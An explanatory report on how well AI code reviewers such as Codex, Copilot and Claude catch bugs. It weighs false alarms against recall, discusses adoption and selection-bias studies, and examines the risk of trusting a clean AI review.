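OpenAI asked experienced software engineers to judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that giving it the whole project and letting it run code helped it find more important problems with fewer false alarms, and that training it specifically for review improved both further. They accepted a modest loss of recall to reduce false alarms.

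Running code matters because a false claim can survive a lot of discussion. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a false claim that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. According to the paper, a single practical test, rather than better arguments, exposed the mistake.

### When a comment is worth showing

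By the formula that Trębacz and colleagues use, a comment is worth its expected saving minus the cost of checking it and the expected cost of a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm costs another 20 in distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth

0.60 × 60 − 10 − 0.40 × 20 = 18 minutes

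while one with a 25% chance loses time:

0.25 × 60 − 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −10 minutes

Setting the value to zero gives the break-even probability:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm) = 30/80 = 37.5%

The reviewer should show comments above this level and withhold the rest. The level depends heavily on who reads the comment and what is at stake. The other rows here are also invented:

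| Situation | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, ordinary bug | 60 min | 10 min | 20 min | 37.5% |
| Programmer, serious security flaw | 600 min | 10 min | 20 min | 5% |
| Labeler who can quickly run a test | 60 min | 3 min | 20 min | 29% |
| Labeler, false alarm that misleads many others too | 60 min | 10 min | 200 min | 81% |

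More false alarms might therefore be acceptable in a labeling pipeline than in an AI code reviewer for programmers. Labelers can't switch the tool off when it annoys them. A programmer's change usually goes through tests and perhaps a colleague's review, whereas a labeler may be the last person to look at an answer before it affects training. But if a critic repeats the same false claim to thousands of labelers, such as the one about the encryption library's name in the earlier example, the false alarms could do enough harm to justify a stricter limit.

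The arithmetic also helps explain why some open-source projects have stopped accepting certain reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the project behind the download tool curl permanently ended its rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. With the figures in the first row, a report with a 5% chance of being right takes 26 minutes more of its reader's time than it saves. Even with the figures in the second row, it saves only about as much time as it takes. These reports came from outside submitters rather than a review tool, but their readers faced the same problem.

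The formula requires the reviewer to estimate P(correct) well. If the reviewer assigns 60% to comments that are right only 30% of the time, each comment loses 6 minutes on average instead of gaining the expected 18.

### How programmers responded

OpenAI's figures come from its December 2025 post:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex that received comments | 36% |
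| Comments on those pull requests that led to a code change | 46% |
| Comments on human-written pull requests that led to a code change | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | over 80% |

If each Codex-written pull request with comments had exactly one, authors would have changed about 17 in every 100 Codex-written pull requests because of the reviewer (0.36 × 0.46). Trębacz and colleagues also give a figure of 52.7% for comments in general, in a passage about OpenAI's own engineering work. If comments were right whenever they led to a code change and wrong otherwise, the average comment would be worth about 12 minutes in the first example above.

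Whether a programmer acts on a comment doesn't reliably show whether the comment was right. Programmers may make a harmless but unnecessary change because that is quicker than checking the comment, especially since Codex can often make the change for them. They may also dismiss a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did several times.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, checked a similar measure independently. They collected 54,713 AI review comments from 341 Python projects on GitHub and counted how often someone marked the discussion as resolved:

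| Reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's own, although marking a discussion as resolved isn't the same as changing the code. Codex comes last, perhaps partly because its comments were about different things. About 89% of its resolved comments concerned code that didn't work properly, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot more often commented on documentation or suggested another approach. A programmer may need an hour to confirm a suspected bug but can accept a better-worded explanation in seconds.

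Cynthia and colleagues also read 76 unresolved Codex discussions in which a programmer had replied. In 12 of them, the programmer said the comment was incorrect. In 17, the programmer had accepted the comment or fixed the problem without marking the discussion as resolved. Unrecorded successes were therefore somewhat more common in this sample than confirmed false alarms. But programmers replied to only about 7% of all unresolved comments, and the lack of a reply doesn't show whether a comment was correct.

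The results look worse under a stricter measure. Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). They counted a reviewer's suggested code as adopted only if the programmer's new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original and stayed in the merged project. Programmers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

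Zhong and colleagues then examined 383 AI suggestions that programmers had answered but not adopted. About 28.7% were incorrect, and another 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled, but in 24.0% the programmer fixed the problem in a different way. CriticGPT's comment on the "/safedir" function would belong in this last group if the programmer had noticed that `commonpath()` alone doesn't protect against symbolic links and had written a different fix. The adoption figure would count the comment as a failure even though it led to a fix.

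The gap between 46% and 53% in OpenAI's data is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or people may respond differently to code they didn't write, for example by discarding the attempt and asking Codex to start again.

### The missing comparison group

OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests have needed later bug fixes, which is closer to what a company wants to know. But it gives no figure, and the models that write much of the code were improving over the same period. Without a comparison to similar pull requests that had no AI review, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the AI reviewer.

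Results from Meta show how misleading such comparisons can be. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve some changes without a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Programmers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents in Meta's live products a fiftieth as often.

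However, RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. One of its filters is a model that predicts which changes will cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. With those figures, a flagged change is

(60/10) / (40/90) = 13.5

times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before any reviewer has read it. RADAR's usual limits are much stricter than this, so selection could account for most of the fiftyfold difference.

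Selection can also make AI review look bad. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. It also used a keyword list to identify noisy comments, which made up most of the comments on 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed. The noise might have discouraged contributors, but people may also have left those pull requests to the AI because nobody wanted the changes.

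A company could get a much better answer by running the reviewer on every pull request and hiding its comments on a random sample, which none of these studies did. If the pull requests in that sample later needed more bug fixes than the rest, the missing comments would be the likely reason.

### Defects that the reviewers missed

A missed bug produces no comment for a programmer to accept or reject, so response rates can't measure recall. To measure it, researchers need a list of bugs from another source.

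Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, took bugs that open-source Python projects had later fixed and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. This is a demanding test because the bugs had got past whatever checks the projects used at the time. The best AI systems found about a third of the 174 bugs. With GPT-5.2, the figure was 46% for severe bugs and 27% for moderate ones.

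The result for Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, most clearly shows the risk of judging a reviewer by its comments. It found 8.1% of the known bugs, yet the models that graded the test rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A company that measured only how much programmers liked the comments would probably conclude that the tool was working well.

Codex's reviewer might do better than the systems Pereira and colleagues built, which didn't run code. The grades are also approximate. On a sample of 60 comments, one of the grading models agreed with the majority of three expert programmers 72% of the time, though the experts often disagreed with each other.

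*OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested Codex on a benchmark with a list of issues to find. Codex found only about 5% of the issues, but 28% of its comments matched one. Some versions of Anthropic's Claude Code found 23–29% of the issues, and 7–8% of their comments matched. Codex's result is roughly what we would expect from a reviewer that comments only when it is confident, although the paper suggests that Codex may simply have stopped too early. The paper also introduces a competing tool, which did best overall, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

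*PROBE* (2026) had models search entire projects for bugs instead of reviewing individual changes. On five projects, Claude Opus 5 found 21.2% of the 755 listed bugs, all of which maintainers had fixed, and 10.0% of its findings matched the list. As with SWR-Bench, this low precision doesn't mean that most of the findings were false, because the list may omit real bugs.

### Reviewing with less computation

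Checking code can take less work than writing it. Codex may have to try several designs before it finds one that works, while a reviewer only has to find one input that makes the code fail. Trębacz and colleagues tested how far this advantage goes by limiting how much reasoning a reviewer based on GPT-5.1-Codex could do and measuring how many of a list of confirmed issues in OpenAI's own code it still found.

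The reviewer caught many of the serious issues with little computation, but its recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code as its compute budget shrank. Perhaps Codex had already found its simpler mistakes by running tests, so the remaining ones took more thought to find. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

This test probably overstates how much a low-compute review finds, because a similar reviewer had already caught every issue on the list. Suppose a project has 100 serious bugs and the earlier reviewer found 40. If the newer reviewer finds 36 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 46%.

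Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, ran a harder test in November 2026, in which three current Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were classified as wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests.

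| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Extra effort clearly helped Opus and Haiku find more defects, whereas in OpenAI's test it mostly reduced false alarms. The bugs may explain the difference, since ordinary tests had already removed the easy ones here. False alarms were fairly rare, with reviewers rejecting correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all models and settings.

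Some of the accepted changes were not clear failures. For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. When Shen and colleagues excluded these 32, they could no longer establish that extra effort helped. They also work on a tool that uses AI review to decide whether code can go ahead, though their conclusion that no setting was a strong safeguard does not promote it.

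### Trusting a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In a talk shortly before the post, Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had already started to rely on the reviewer in this way, though the number of problems that slipped through did not yet seem large. At launch, OpenAI recommended using the reviewer in addition to human review.

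The results from Shen and colleagues give a rough idea of what a clean review is worth. They counted about 17% of the Django changes that had passed ordinary tests as wrong. If a reviewer accepts 45% of wrong changes and 91% of correct ones, the share of accepted changes that are still wrong is

0.17 × 0.45 / (0.17 × 0.45 + 0.83 × 0.91) ≈ 9%

So a clean review roughly halves the risk. That is worth a few cents, but a programmer who stops checking the code because of it could easily lose the benefit.

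Many companies seem to rely on AI to both write and review code. In a survey of engineers and their managers in the US and Europe, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

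Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, used public GitHub data to identify 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents, and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. In most of the pull requests with an AI review, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This was true of 54.1% of those written by Codex. The data covers only AI reviewers, so people may also have reviewed many of these pull requests.

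AI review may not relieve the pressure that leads people to rely on it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The busiest teams may have been the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a benefit. Respondents found it more useful when their organization set aside time for review, when authors checked their code more before submitting it, and when reviewers focused on the most important concerns.
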